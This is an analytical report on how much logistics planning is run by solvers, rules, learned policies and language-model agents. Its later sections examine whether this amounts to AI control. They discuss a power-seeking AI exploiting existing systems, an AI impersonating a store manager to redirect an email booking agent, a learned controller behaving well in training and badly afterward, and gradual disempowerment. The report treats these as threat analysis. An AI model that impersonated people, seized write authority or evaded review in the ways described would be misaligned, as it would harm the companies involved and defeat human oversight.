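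In 2026 the company added the Lean AI Engineer, which studies a customer's whole network in 25 to 30 minutes and looks for improvements. In Kass's examples, it suggests replacing three partial truckloads a week to the same place with one full truck, or moving part of a long truck journey to rail. The customer can turn down either suggestion. However, Kass also says the Engineer "adapts logic and influences future decisions" in the Planner. If it can change the Planner's rules without approval, it has more authority than an agent that books a single truck, because a changed rule affects every later shipment.

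C.H. Robinson announced its forwarding agents for ocean and air freight in October 2026, and so far they mainly produce price quotes. Logistics Update Africa's *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* reports more than 80,000 quotes for over 3,600 customers. A quote takes two or three minutes, down from up to a day for air freight and up to three days for ocean freight. For a shipment from Shanghai, one agent works out which of the city's two ports the customer means. Another checks the terminals' websites daily for fee changes and watches for emails about them.

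These agents also make some planning choices. If a customer wants goods moved from a German factory to Chicago and doesn't name a port, an agent can suggest Hamburg, Bremerhaven or Rotterdam, along with the inland route by truck, rail or barge. When freight has to share a container, an agent chooses the consolidation center. C.H. Robinson says the agents make "decisions like routing" while humans keep oversight. A customer can still reject a quote that uses a bad port.

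Booking is less advanced. The agents began managing ocean booking requests in China in August, and the company expects to extend this worldwide by early 2027. Its technology chief, Mike Neill, says there is "more work to do" before all the steps are automatic. Ten years of online forms and data connections had automated only about 5 percent of ocean and air booking requests. One reason is that the broker gives quotes to a customer, but the customer's suppliers make the bookings, and one customer may have 50 suppliers. Suppliers don't have to install anything to work with agents that read email.

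Much of the remaining work is following up with people. When a carrier hasn't confirmed that it picked up a partial load, one agent phones the carrier and another decides what to do next. C.H. Robinson reports that agents now make 95 percent of these checks, and that trucks make 42 percent fewer unnecessary return trips. Previously, if staff couldn't find out what had happened, they offered the shipment to carriers again, and a second truck sometimes arrived for freight that had already left. Johnson (2025) reports in an overview of logistics software that other companies are building agents too. One is project44, which tracks shipments for their owners. Its agents communicate with carriers, which is also closer to following up than to planning routes.

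All these figures come from the companies that sell the service, and some are hard to compare. C.H. Robinson reported "more than 30" agents in its February 2026 annual report and "hundreds" in a March press release (C.H. Robinson, 2026). The company probably didn't build hundreds of agents in a month, so it may have changed what it counts as an agent. The press release also reports that on-time pickup was 7 percent better for truckloads when AI handled their orders and appointments. But if the agents handle the clear emails and staff handle the confusing ones, the agents' shipments would do better even if using AI made no difference.

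### Whose language model the agents run on

C.H. Robinson calls its agents proprietary, but at least some of them have used another company's language models. Microsoft's *C.H. Robinson overcomes decades-old barriers to automate the logistics industry* (2024) describes email agents that used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, so handling a customer's request for a quote depended on systems from all three companies.

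The arrangement may have changed since. LangChain reports that C.H. Robinson built its agents so that engineers could easily switch between models. A 2025 company announcement refers to "proprietary large language models fine-tuned for freight transactions". Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, so these could still be OpenAI's models with extra training on freight data. The company's annual report describes its use of large language models but doesn't name a provider.

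An agent that depends on an outside provider can fail even when the broker has changed nothing. If the provider's service goes down, the agent stops answering emails, although orders that arrive through data connections can continue. If the provider replaces a model, the new one may interpret the same emails differently. A broker that can switch models can leave a provider more easily, but it still has to test the replacement on its own emails and tools.

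NVIDIA's design runs on M2.5, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, and users can either call the model over the internet or run a copy on their own machines. A provider can't switch off a local copy, so running one makes companies less dependent on a few providers, but they have to maintain the model themselves. If many brokers use the same two or three hosted models, one outage could stop their email agents at the same time. One broker's supplier in 2024 isn't enough evidence to tell whether the industry already depends on so few models.

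### A language model against a stock rule

Company reports rarely compare a language model with older software on the same task, so they don't show which makes better planning decisions. Baek and colleagues made this comparison for stock control. Their test, InventoryBench, has 1,320 cases, each with one product and a fixed sequence of demand. The researchers invented the demand in 720 cases and used H&M clothing sales in the other 600. In each period, the decision-maker sees the stock, past demand and past deliveries, and chooses how much to order. Customers who find the shelf empty don't come back for the product.

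The researchers compared four methods. The first was a rule, the capped base-stock policy, which used the average and spread of all past demand. The second was a language model that chose the order itself. In the third, the model received the rule's recommendation and assumptions and could override the recommendation. In the fourth, the model estimated demand and delivery times, and the rule calculated the order from these estimates. The program made a new call to the model in every period, but the model could leave short notes for later calls, for example that demand had doubled.

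The score is the profit divided by what the company would earn if it met all demand and never had stock left over, with losses counted as zero. A score of 1 is therefore practically impossible. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

| Who sets the order | All 1,320 cases | Reliable delivery, invented demand | Reliable delivery, H&M demand | Unreliable delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
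| Rule alone | 0.445 | 0.677 | 0.486 | 0.154 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.630 | 0.488 | 0.353 |
| Model, advised by the rule | 0.538 | 0.689 | 0.525 | 0.385 |
| Rule, fed by the model | 0.501 | 0.709 | 0.537 | 0.218 |

The model's overall lead over the rule comes entirely from the last column. In those 440 cases, each order was equally likely to arrive after one, two or three periods, or never. The rule can't detect lost orders, while the model could detect that a delivery was long overdue. But few suppliers lose a quarter of all orders, and a programmer could add a line to the rule to cancel overdue ones. The last column shows that the model can handle a problem nobody prepared it for, but not that a company needs a language model to deal with lost orders.

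With reliable delivery, the best method was to have the model estimate demand and the rule do the arithmetic. The model was good at detecting steady changes. When demand trended upward, the model alone scored 0.749, while the rule alone scored 0.626 because it gave old, low sales the same weight as recent ones. Feeding the model's estimates to the rule raised the score to 0.791. On the H&M products, the model could also use general knowledge, such as when people buy swimwear.

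The rule did better than the model when demand varied randomly around a constant average, scoring 0.802 against 0.653, partly because the model sometimes treated noise as a real change. The model also tracked outstanding orders poorly when delivery took four periods and several were on their way at once.

A less obvious weakness was that the model hardly responded to costs. In some cases a lost sale cost as much as holding a leftover unit for one period, and in others it cost 19 times as much. A good planner would hold much more stock in the second case, but the model had stock left over in 76 percent of periods, compared with 74 percent in the first. With the rule, that share rose from 47 to 60 percent.

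Baek and colleagues also tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. Developers have since replaced all three models with newer ones, so the exact scores are out of date. Newer models may well keep better track of orders and costs. The advantage of using a formula for arithmetic is more likely to last, since the formula is exact and takes almost no compute.

### Adding a person

The classroom experiment in which 69 students improved on the stock rule also tested the language model. For each product, a student worked in one of three ways, assigned at random. Students scored highest when they saw both the rule's and the model's recommendations, along with the model's written reasons.

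| Who sets the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.376 |
| Model, advised by the rule | 0.482 |
| Student, advised by the rule | 0.466 |
| Student, advised by the rule and the model | 0.534 |
| Model, with a student's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

The difference between 0.534 and 0.482 could have arisen merely because weak students followed the model and strong ones ignored it. Baek and colleagues therefore estimated the share of students who did better with the model than either the student or the model would have done alone. This share was at least 30 to 60 percent, depending on the product. Students helped most when the model's reasoning failed, for example when it failed to infer that an order was lost.

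The last row matters for companies that want people to supervise agents without approving each action. Students who could only give the model occasional guidance did no better than the model alone. Baek and colleagues caution that a stronger model or a better way of giving guidance could change this result. The participants were also students, not professional planners.

Approving every order takes time, which the experiment didn't measure. A student with one product can read the model's reasons each time, but a large retailer could have people review only a small share of its orders, perhaps those where the rule and the model recommend very different quantities.

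## How much of logistics planning each kind of system runs

People who build logistics software often say that solvers, heuristics and rules still do most of the routing and planning, despite what advertisements claim. This is probably true of planning truck routes and reordering shelf stock. But nobody has measured the overall share, which depends heavily on what is included.

Suppose ten distributors serve a region. Nine small ones plan their routes by hand and make 10 deliveries a day each, while the tenth uses a routing heuristic to plan 900. The heuristic is used by 10 percent of the companies but plans 91 percent of the deliveries. If each of the large distributor's deliveries carries €2,000 of groceries and each of the small ones' carries €50,000 of machinery, the heuristic plans 29 percent of the goods by value. And if a dispatcher at the large distributor approves every route, none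 of the heuristic's plans go ahead without human approval.

### Companies that report using AI

Official statistics count the companies that use AI, rather than those that use solvers or rules. The American survey counts a business if it used AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Fewer than 10 percent of transportation businesses reported doing so, according to Garcia Luna (2026), *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*. Data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* gives European figures, and Statistics Netherlands (CBS) gives Dutch ones in *Companies using AI above all for marketing or sales*. For Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) gives the rate for all businesses in *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026),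 and Mitchell (2026), *Transport & storage firms boost AI use by 11 points*, gives the ONS rate for transport.

| Place and date | All companies using AI | Transport and storage |
|---|---|---|
| United States, winter 2025–26 | 18% | under 10% |
| European Union, 2025 | 20% | generally below 12% |
| Netherlands, 2025 | about 17% | 6 to 7% |
| United Kingdom, spring and summer 2026 | 29% | 27% |

The British transport rate is more than double the others. It had risen 11 percentage points since December, so the later date may explain part of the difference, but the wording of the question may explain more. Until November 2025, the American survey counted only AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 10 percent of businesses reported using it. Garcia Luna reports that the rate rose to 20 percent once the question covered all business functions.

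Few of the companies that use AI apply it to moving goods. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in the American survey that AI is used least in distribution, production and sourcing, and most in sales and marketing, where 52 percent of AI users apply it. For the Dutch survey, NL Times' *One in six Dutch companies now uses AI* puts marketing and sales at 35 percent and logistics last, at 4 percent. These must be percentages of AI users, since only one company in six uses AI, so fewer than one Dutch company in a hundred uses it for logistics. Many of the companies that don't, such as accounting firms, have few goods to move.

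A trucking company that doesn't use AI may plan with an excellent route optimizer or on a whiteboard, so these low rates don't show that solvers and rules run everything else. Yu, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2025) write in *SmartAPS* that many potential customers can't afford an advanced planning system, the kind of software that contains a solver, because consultants have to customize and maintain it. Most of them work for Huawei, and they are presenting a cheaper alternative, so they have a reason to stress the cost. But their account fits the supermarket chains that Bandara and colleagues describe, where staff plan in spreadsheets. De Man and Strandhagen argued in 2018 that spreadsheets still dominated, even over dedicated planning systems. At the typical small company, people with spreadsheets may well do the planning, rather than any of the kinds of program this report distinguishes.

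Counting companies also gives a corner shop the same weight as Walmart. When businesses are weighted by number of employees, the share of American businesses using AI rises from 18 to 32 percent, according to the abstract of the working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that about 14 percent of retail businesses use AI, but the rate is 37 percent among businesses of all kinds with at least 250 employees. Only about 10 percent of the businesses contacted answered the Census Bureau's detailed AI questions, and they may differ from the rest.

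Surveys by software sellers give far higher numbers. The logistics software company Descartes surveyed 300 senior decision-makers at European shippers and logistics companies in 2025. Only 3 percent said they did not use AI, and 37 percent said they used it for route and load optimization, according to IT Supply Chain's *Only 3% of European shippers & logistics service providers do not yet use AI*. But another seller, the freight platform company Transporeon, surveyed over 230 executives and concluded that most companies are in the early stages of using AI to manage transport, according to IT Supply Chain's *Transportation Industry at AI Inflection Point as Adoption Accelerates*.

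### Decisions made and goods moved

No official survey counts how many logistics planning decisions each kind of system makes. *OR/MS Today*, the magazine of INFORMS, has surveyed vehicle routing software for many years, but the sellers answer the questions about their own products. The survey is useful for finding out what the products can do, but not for estimating how many trucks each method routes.

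The best remaining evidence is papers about individual companies, usually written with the company's own staff. These include papers on ORION at UPS (Holland and colleagues, 2017), the railroad CSX (Gorman, Acharya and Sellers, 2010), the clothing chain Zara (Caro and colleagues, 2010) and Delta Air Lines (Subramanian and colleagues, 1994). The table also includes the Walmart, Amazon and JD.com systems described in earlier sections.

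| Company | What the software decides | Main method | Known extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPS | Order of a driver's stops | Heuristic | 55,000 American drivers |
| Walmart | Grocery routes and trailer loading | Heuristics, some MIPs | 117 distribution centers |
| CSX | Where to send empty railcars | Solver | One of the largest American railroads |
| Delta | Which type of aircraft flies each leg | MIP solver | About 2,500 flights a day |
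| Zara | How many of each garment a store receives | Forecast, then MIP solver | Stores worldwide |
| Amazon | How much stock to buy | Learned policy | Real use, share of orders unpublished |
| JD.com | How much stock to buy | Learned policy | Field experiment |

Delta mainly carries passengers, but matching aircraft to flights is the same sort of problem as matching trucks to loads. The companies may have changed these systems since the papers were published.

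Every system in the table that plans routes and vehicles is a solver or a heuristic. This is decent evidence for the claim, but the sample is biased. UPS and Walmart both won the Franz Edelman Award, which INFORMS gives for successful operations research, so a list drawn from papers like theirs was likely to favor optimization. Researchers who build learned policies publish at machine-learning conferences instead, and companies whose systems failed mostly don't publish.

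In a count of planning decisions, most would come from stock rules. The retailer in the earlier example has 235 million stock positions, which means more than 4,000 reviews for every route that ORION plans in a day. If a fixed formula makes each review, rule engines make nearly all of that retailer's planning decisions. But each of those decisions is trivial, and changing a single route may matter more than changing a thousand reorders.

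Counting by value can also mislead, because a figure for the "freight" that AI manages may be the price of the transport, which can be far smaller than the value of the goods. Computer Weekly puts the freight in C.H. Robinson's roughly 37 million yearly shipments at $23 billion, or about $620 a shipment, which looks like the price of transport. Comparing that figure with a retailer's sales would be a mistake.

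### Plans that go ahead without approval

Simple programs probably lead this count too, because they can often book a carrier from a routing guide without approval, while Load Planner's routes need approval. C.H. Robinson claims to handle 92 percent of its fourth-party shipments autonomously. If that is accurate, the broker's agents are the main reason to doubt this ranking.

People also change many automatic recommendations before carrying them out. Fildes and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 demand forecasts from four supply-chain companies, where planners routinely adjusted the software's numbers by hand. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, but small ones often reduced it. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) studied 19,417 combinations of product and store in a supermarket chain with automated ordering. Store managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quiet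 ones, which spread out the work of unpacking and shelving. Counting these orders as the software's decisions would be accurate for most quantities but not for when the goods arrived.

Both studies are more than fifteen years old, and companies may override their software less often now. The recent American survey doesn't cover approval. Its closest finding is that 66 percent of businesses that use AI do so only to supplement tasks employees already perform, according to Bonney and colleagues.

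### Why hybrids defeat a simple tally

Suppose a learned model forecasts that store 14 will sell 90 cases of yogurt before its next delivery. A stock formula adds a reserve of 10 and subtracts the 30 on the shelf, which gives an order of 70. The truck is nearly full, so a solver divides the space among the stores and allocates only 60 cases to store 14. All three programs contributed to that figure, and a survey could count each as a different kind of system.

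Crediting whichever program made the difference gives an answer that changes from day to day. On this day, a forecast 10 cases lower, at 80, would have had no effect, because the formula would have requested 60 cases and the store would still have received 60. On a day with room in the truck, the store would have received all 70 cases requested, and the lower forecast would have reduced the delivery by 10. The same three programs can therefore be "mostly a solver" before a holiday, when trucks are full, and "mostly a learned model" the week after.

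Published research mixes the methods in the same way. *Artificial Intelligence in Supply Chain Optimization* (Galande, Mohammadi Jozani and Büyüktahtakın, 2025) reviews 199 papers that combine machine learning with optimization, 117 of them on transport and logistics. Machine learning mostly estimated the optimization model's inputs or helped find the solution. However, a popular research topic may not be common in warehouses.

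Yu and colleagues' system puts a language model between the factory planner and the solver. The planner can type a question, such as how a delivery of 100 kg of rubber on a certain date would affect the production plan. The language model selects a ready-made tool, which can call Huawei's solver. Planners in a user study said that such analyses could take a few hours instead of one or two days, because they no longer had to wait for a consultant. A company that installs this system becomes a user of language-model agents, but its solver may also make more plans than before, so growth in one kind of system isn't evidence that another is shrinking.

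The one direct figure on replacement comes from the NC Department of Commerce, which reports that 16.1 percent of American businesses that use AI say it replaced existing software or equipment. About 18 percent of businesses use AI, so that is roughly 3 percent of all businesses. The question covers every kind of software, so the share that replaced a planning system must be smaller.

### Old optimization under a new name

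Walmart's "AI-powered" routing software is the clearest case of relabeling other methods as AI, since its core is heuristics and mixed-integer programs. Researchers do this too. Galande and colleagues left out papers on genetic algorithms and similar heuristics unless they had a learning component, because most such papers "use the term 'AI' superficially".

Sellers can defend the AI label on the grounds that search was part of AI long before machine learning dominated the field, and AI textbooks still teach it. The label can also be partly accurate in the newer sense. Huawei's OptVerse AI Solver, for example, does include machine learning. Computer Weekly lists SAP, Oracle, Microsoft and Salesforce among the companies now building generative and agentic AI into supply-chain software, and these additions are real even where the underlying planning engine is old.

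Relabeling solvers as AI can inflate the statistics on AI use. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, defines AI as systems that use technologies such as text mining, speech recognition and machine learning to "predict, recommend or decide", according to CDE Almería's *8% of EU enterprises used AI technologies in 2023*. That list doesn't include solvers, but a manager who bought one as an "AI-powered" route planner will probably still report using AI. If the seller of the large distributor's heuristic renamed it "AI" at the next update, the region's reported AI use could go from zero to 10 percent of companies and 91 percent of deliveries with no change to any route. Such labeling may partly explain why 37 percent of Descartes' respondents said they optimize routes with AI.

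Surveys are also likely to miss some AI use. A purchasing clerk may not know that the forecast on the screen comes from a learned model. In North Carolina, 10.4 percent of businesses answered "don't know" when asked whether they use AI.

### Where learned models may already lead

The best counterexamples to the claim that rules run most stock planning are in purchasing. The policies that Madeka and colleagues built at Amazon and Qi and colleagues built with JD.com output the order quantity directly, without a separate formula or solver. Both companies are very large. If Amazon let such a policy place most of its orders, the claim would look much weaker when measured by value, even if a million smaller companies kept their reorder points. The published work doesn't report how much of Amazon's buying the policy controls.

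The claim is also doubtful for forecasting. Learned models led the M5 forecasting competition, and a large retailer has good reason to use them. But most teams in the competition did worse than exponential smoothing, so a company that still uses that method doesn't necessarily have worse forecasts.

AI adoption is also growing fast enough that any estimate will soon be out of date. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), around 9 percent of American businesses planned at the beginning of 2025 to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that share were using it. Retailers' current plans would raise the share of them using AI from about 14 percent to about 17 percent.

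The evidence favors the claim for vehicle routes at large companies, and probably for the number of stock decisions. It is too thin to rank the methods by value of goods, and among small companies the most common alternative to all of them may be a person using a spreadsheet. Better surveys would only partly help, because respondents often don't know what their software contains. A company could learn more by rerunning a month of its own orders, replacing one component of its planning software at a time with a simple substitute, such as last year's sales in place of the learned forecast, and counting how many orders change.

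## Whether automated planning is already control by AI

One argument for worrying about planning systems has four steps:

1. The movement of goods depends on automated decisions.
2. The systems that make these decisions are AI.
3. A power-seeking AI can use AI that is already in place.
4. A power-seeking AI would therefore start with leverage over the movement of goods.

A power-seeking AI is one that tries to gain influence, either for its own sake or because influence would help with some other aim.

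The claim about dependence is broadly right for large companies, although people with spreadsheets probably still plan much of small companies' freight. But people can still intervene when a company depends on software. Walmart relies on its routing software every day, and its staff still change the routes.

The bigger problem is that the argument uses "AI" in two senses. The systems behind most logistics decisions are AI only if the word covers reorder rules and routing heuristics, which is a defensible use. But the claim that one AI can use another is plausible only for a much narrower class of programs. Suppose the distributor has a language-model agent that reads email and books trucks. Another AI could email it, pose as a store manager and ask for a delivery to a different address, and the agent might comply. A rule that refills stock to 100 cases when it falls to 40 doesn't read messages,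 so a message can't change what it orders. To do that, an AI would need a password, as a human thief would, to edit one of the two numbers or the stock record.

If "AI" has the broad meaning throughout the argument, calling a program AI doesn't give other AIs access to it, and if it has the narrow meaning throughout, most of the systems that move goods aren't AI. A defender could repair the argument by replacing "AI" with "software" and claiming only that a power-seeking AI can use any software over which it has write authority. That is true, but the argument then depends on how the AI would get write authority and whether people would carry out its plans. The original version does become more convincing as companies replace forms and rules with agents that read text.

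### DART and the Gulf War

The best-known historical example is the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which American forces used to plan transport in the 1991 Gulf War. Nick Bostrom cites it as an AI success in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the idea of AI takeover to a wide audience. A reader might conclude that AI was already running military logistics more than thirty years ago.

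Hedberg (2002) gives a more modest account. As American forces began to deploy to Saudi Arabia, Ted Kral, a program manager at the technology company BBN, thought of building an "AI-based decision support system" to help people plan the movement of troops and equipment from Europe. Military planners kept a very large file of which units and supplies had to go where, and by when. The system, DART, let them edit this file quickly and simulate whether the available ships and aircraft could carry out the plan. Officers still decided what to ship, and if the simulation showed that cargo would arrive late, the planners changed the plan and tried again.

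The wartime version was probably also an early one. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) documented the finished system for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, almost two years after the war ended.

DART is famous mainly for the money it is supposed to have saved, but savings wouldn't show that it had any authority. A tool that greatly shortens planning can save a lot of money while people make every decision. Hedberg reports that Victor Reis, DARPA's director, claimed DART had paid back the agency's 30 years of investment in AI within a few months. Reis's agency had funded the research, so he had an interest in a generous estimate.

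Bostrom doesn't claim that DART had such authority. In the same part of the book, he distinguishes narrow systems from those with general problem-solving ability and counts essentially all systems then in use as narrow. DART is therefore a good example of planning software that people call AI, but not of an AI that controlled where goods went.

### Searching for a plan and steering events

"Control" is ambiguous too. A thermostat controls a room's temperature in the engineering sense, but the person who sets it has the control that matters to people in the room, because that person chooses how warm it will be. Similarly, a planning system can keep shelves at a target level while people choose the target.

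The alignment researcher Abram Demski distinguishes two kinds of optimization in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process tries many candidates, gets feedback on how good each is, and returns one of them. Trying a bad candidate only wastes time. A control process acts in the world as events unfold, so it gets only one path. Each action counts and can change which actions are possible later. Demski's standard example is a heat-seeking missile, which can't try several routes and then choose the best.

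A control process can also contain a search. A chess program is a control process because it has to play one game well and each move is final, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible continuations. Demski notes that the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it. Even an excellent search can then lead to poor control, because it only finds what is best according to the program's model of the world.

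| System | Does it compare candidate plans? | Does it respond as events unfold? |
|---|---|---|
| MIP solver | Yes | No, it stops once it returns a plan |
| Reorder rule | No | Yes, at every stock review |
| Learned ordering policy | Usually only during training | Yes |
| Language-model agent | It can, often by calling a solver | It can, if it has the tools |

A MIP solver does almost nothing but select a plan. If a truck breaks down an hour later, the plan stays the same until someone runs the solver again.

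A reorder rule is the reverse, a thermostat in Demski's terms, because it restores the stock level without comparing possible orders. Suppose a store has 80 cases of yogurt and finds that 30 have spoiled. Staff correct the count to 50, and sales bring it down to 40. The rule then orders 60 more, which brings the stock back to 100 even though nobody had planned for the spoilage.

A learned ordering policy also steers. Training searched through many versions of the policy, but the finished policy usually just turns today's stock and forecast into an order quantity. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, worries about an exception in which a developer trains a controller without realizing that it has learned to search for actions itself, using a measure of success that only resembles the intended one. Such a controller could behave well in training and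 badly afterward. This seems unlikely for a small network that only outputs order quantities, but it is a reason to know what a larger policy computes as well as how it scored.

An agent can both search and steer. For example, it might detect that a truck is late, run a solver to find new routes, choose one and rebook the deliveries. Many agents do much less. An agent that turns an email into an order form doesn't compare plans or track what happens next.

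The table treats each program separately, but companies rarely use them that way. If a distributor runs its solver every morning on fresh data, the whole arrangement steers and has a search inside it, like the chess program. Staff are part of the controller if they enter the data and approve the plan, but software does all the steering if the solver reads the stock database and sends routes straight to drivers. The same solver can be used either way, so how much control software has depends on what connects the solver to the trucks.

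### What counts as an optimizer

How much worse things would be without a system is not a reliable measure of its control. Filan gives two counterexamples. A bottle would lose its water without its cap, but the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in, and it isn't optimizing for anything. Filan also couldn't earn money without his liver, but it would be odd to say that his liver is maximizing his bank balance.

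In logistics, too, it is easy to mistake dependence on a program for control by it. A distributor's profits would collapse if it lost its stock database, but the database doesn't choose where anything goes.

The test can also miss a system that is optimizing, as Filan points out in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. If a dispatcher stood ready to find exactly the same routes whenever the routing software failed, removing the software would make no difference to the company's costs, even though the software had done all the optimizing. Filan concludes that a good definition of optimization should depend on what happens inside a system, but he doesn't offer one.

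In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint instead asks whether a whole physical system tends to reach a small set of target states from many starting points, even when something disturbs it. A ball in a valley does this weakly. A team building a house does it strongly, because the team would rebuild a wall that someone knocked down overnight. Billiard balls on a table don't do it, since moving one changes where the others end up.

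By this definition, the distributor is an optimizing system because its staff, trucks and software together get yogurt to the stores on most days, despite breakdowns and late suppliers. Flint would decline to say which part optimizes, just as he declines to say whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. A demand forecast by itself isn't an optimizing system, even if it comes from a large neural network.

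*Defining optimization*, a page on research into the foundations of agency, acknowledges that the field has no accepted formal definition. Demski calls his distinction rough and says he is still somewhat confused about it. So these accounts can't settle by definition whether a given planning system is "in control", but they do help identify what one would have to check.

Flint's most relevant idea here is retargetability, meaning that a tiny change can give a system a new target while leaving it just as effective. The store that sells fresh lunches orders 126 a day because a lost sale costs it €9 and a leftover lunch costs €1. If someone changes the 9 to 0.25, the critical fractile falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and the same formula orders 83 lunches, about a third fewer. The software all still works as designed.

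The original argument is right that planning software is often easy to retarget, and that a company's trucks and warehouses will follow the new target. But a clerk with the right password could make the same edit, and the formula's simplicity makes that easier. The manager is also part of the system, and may phone someone on seeing empty shelves. If the staff notice the change and reverse it, it has disrupted the company's operations without giving anyone control of them.

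Whether automated planning is already control by AI therefore depends on the kind of control in question. Software has controlled stock levels for decades, mostly through rules too simple to have aims. People still choose the goals of the systems in the earlier sections, including which costs the learned policies at Amazon and JD.com are meant to reduce. None of these systems lets an AI decide where goods go according to its own aims.

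### Pressure to remove the person

Even if people choose the targets today, they could gradually stop doing so. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that they don't have to stop. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another. Karnofsky calls such a program a tool. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would score highest, but a tool shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action out. He expected this to work even for very intelligent systems, giving people most of the benefit with far less danger.

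Logistics software fits this description well. IBM's transport program, for example, can offer a load to a carrier automatically or let the shipper choose. But this example also shows a weakness in Karnofsky's case, because a company that has kept a person between calculating and acting can remove that person by changing a setting.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that companies will let AI act without human approval. The first reason is economic. When one step in a process gets faster, the remaining steps take up a larger share of the total time. Suppose replanning after a breakdown takes ten minutes, half for the software and half for a dispatcher's approval. Infinitely fast software would only cut this to five minutes. Removing the approval step as well would cut it to almost nothing.

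Gwern also expects people to become worse at checking. They lose practice, and as the software improves, their corrections start to do more harm than good. This happened in "advanced chess", in which a human and a program play as a team. By around 2007, according to Gwern, the human partners' mistakes increasingly decided games.

His other reason is that agents can learn more, because they can choose which data to collect. For example, the lunch store's sales records can't show demand above what it ordered, and a forecasting tool has only those records. An agent that sets the order could try 140 lunches for a few days and find out how many people were leaving without lunch. It would waste some food but might make better decisions for months afterward. Karnofsky anticipated this objection, arguing that a tool can recommend an experiment for a person to approve. That would work for the store,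 which only needs to run the experiment occasionally. It is less practical if the software must experiment with thousands of products every day.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool searching for the best plan may find one that gives the tool itself more to do, because a capable AI is among its owner's most valuable resources. This might apply to a general planner that can propose anything, but not to a MIP solver with variables for trucks and pallets, because no combination of their values represents giving the solver more authority.

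The economic argument has gained support since Gwern made it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the danger of superhuman AI, points out that AI companies are deliberately making their models more agentic because customers want this. C.H. Robinson's email agents are the kind of product to expect if Gwern's argument is right.

But the pressure is stronger for some decisions than for others. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, accepts that competition will push people to hand over tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, where a delay of seconds can mean losing. Strategic decisions are slower and have higher stakes. An AI that can make an excellent strategic decision can also suggest several excellent options, so a person can choose among them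 and lose little. Drexler therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority.

Quoting a price is tactical, while deciding where to build a warehouse is strategic. So far, the evidence from logistics mostly fits Drexler's distinction. C.H. Robinson sends quotes without approval, but customers can turn down its software's proposals to redesign their networks. Walmart's truck routes fall in between, since staff still review these daily decisions. Human judgment still added something in the inventory experiment by Baek and colleagues, where students advised by a language model did better than the model alone, unlike in chess, where human help no longer improves the best programs' play.

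The line between tactics and strategy is less firm than Drexler suggests, however, because small decisions accumulate. If software books the cheapest carrier for every load, a few carriers may get all the work and the others may leave the region. The company would then depend on those few carriers without anyone having chosen this, and managers would have no alternatives when they next review their strategy. C.H. Robinson claims that its network-planning software also "influences future decisions" in the program that handles shipments, which also suggests that the two levels can merge.

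To find out whether human reviewers still have control, a company could slip some bad plans into the queue and see how many the reviewers catch. This would be more informative than counting how often reviewers change a plan, since a low count may mean only that the plans are good.

### Losing control without a seizure

Some researchers think that people could lose control even if no AI tries to take it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes one such scenario, a "production web". Companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions, then let it replace the managers. The most automated companies work faster, so the others have to follow or go out of business. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing come to trade mainly with one another. Eventually they use up resources that people need to live, and by then people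 depend on them too much to shut them down.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them. People would keep their formal rights, but using them would change less and less.

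Suppose three distributors supply a region's food, and each spends €300,000 a year on planners who could run its deliveries by hand. Each expects its software to fail for a week once in twenty years. Without the planners, such a failure would cost the company €2 million, or €100,000 a year on average. Each company therefore saves €200,000 a year by letting its planners go. But if all three use the same software supplier, a single failure could stop most of the region's food deliveries for a week. The harm to residents could be far greater than the companies' combined loss of €6 million, and none of the companies counts that harm when deciding whether to keep its planners.

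Every manager in this example can still switch the software off, but they won't, because the trucks would stop. No AI has gained anything, so the example doesn't support the argument that a power-seeking AI would start with leverage over goods. But the companies' dependence on the software would make it more dangerous for a misaligned AI to get into it, because companies with no other way to deliver food would be slower to shut it down.

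The later stages of Critch's story are much further from present logistics. The distributor's yogurt goes to stores where people decide whether to buy it. If the software orders the wrong products, they stay on the shelf and the company loses money. This feedback comes from customers, so it would continue even if software planned every delivery. It would weaken if people no longer had the income to buy the products, or if most freight moved between automated factories that sold little to households. A rising share of freight between such factories would be evidence for Critch's account.

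Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise that people will hand over control so readily. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations have to change how they work before they can use it. They also think companies have good commercial reasons to keep AI under control, since a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth using. Audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and limits on what each program may access can provide control without requiring people to be smarter than the AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work.

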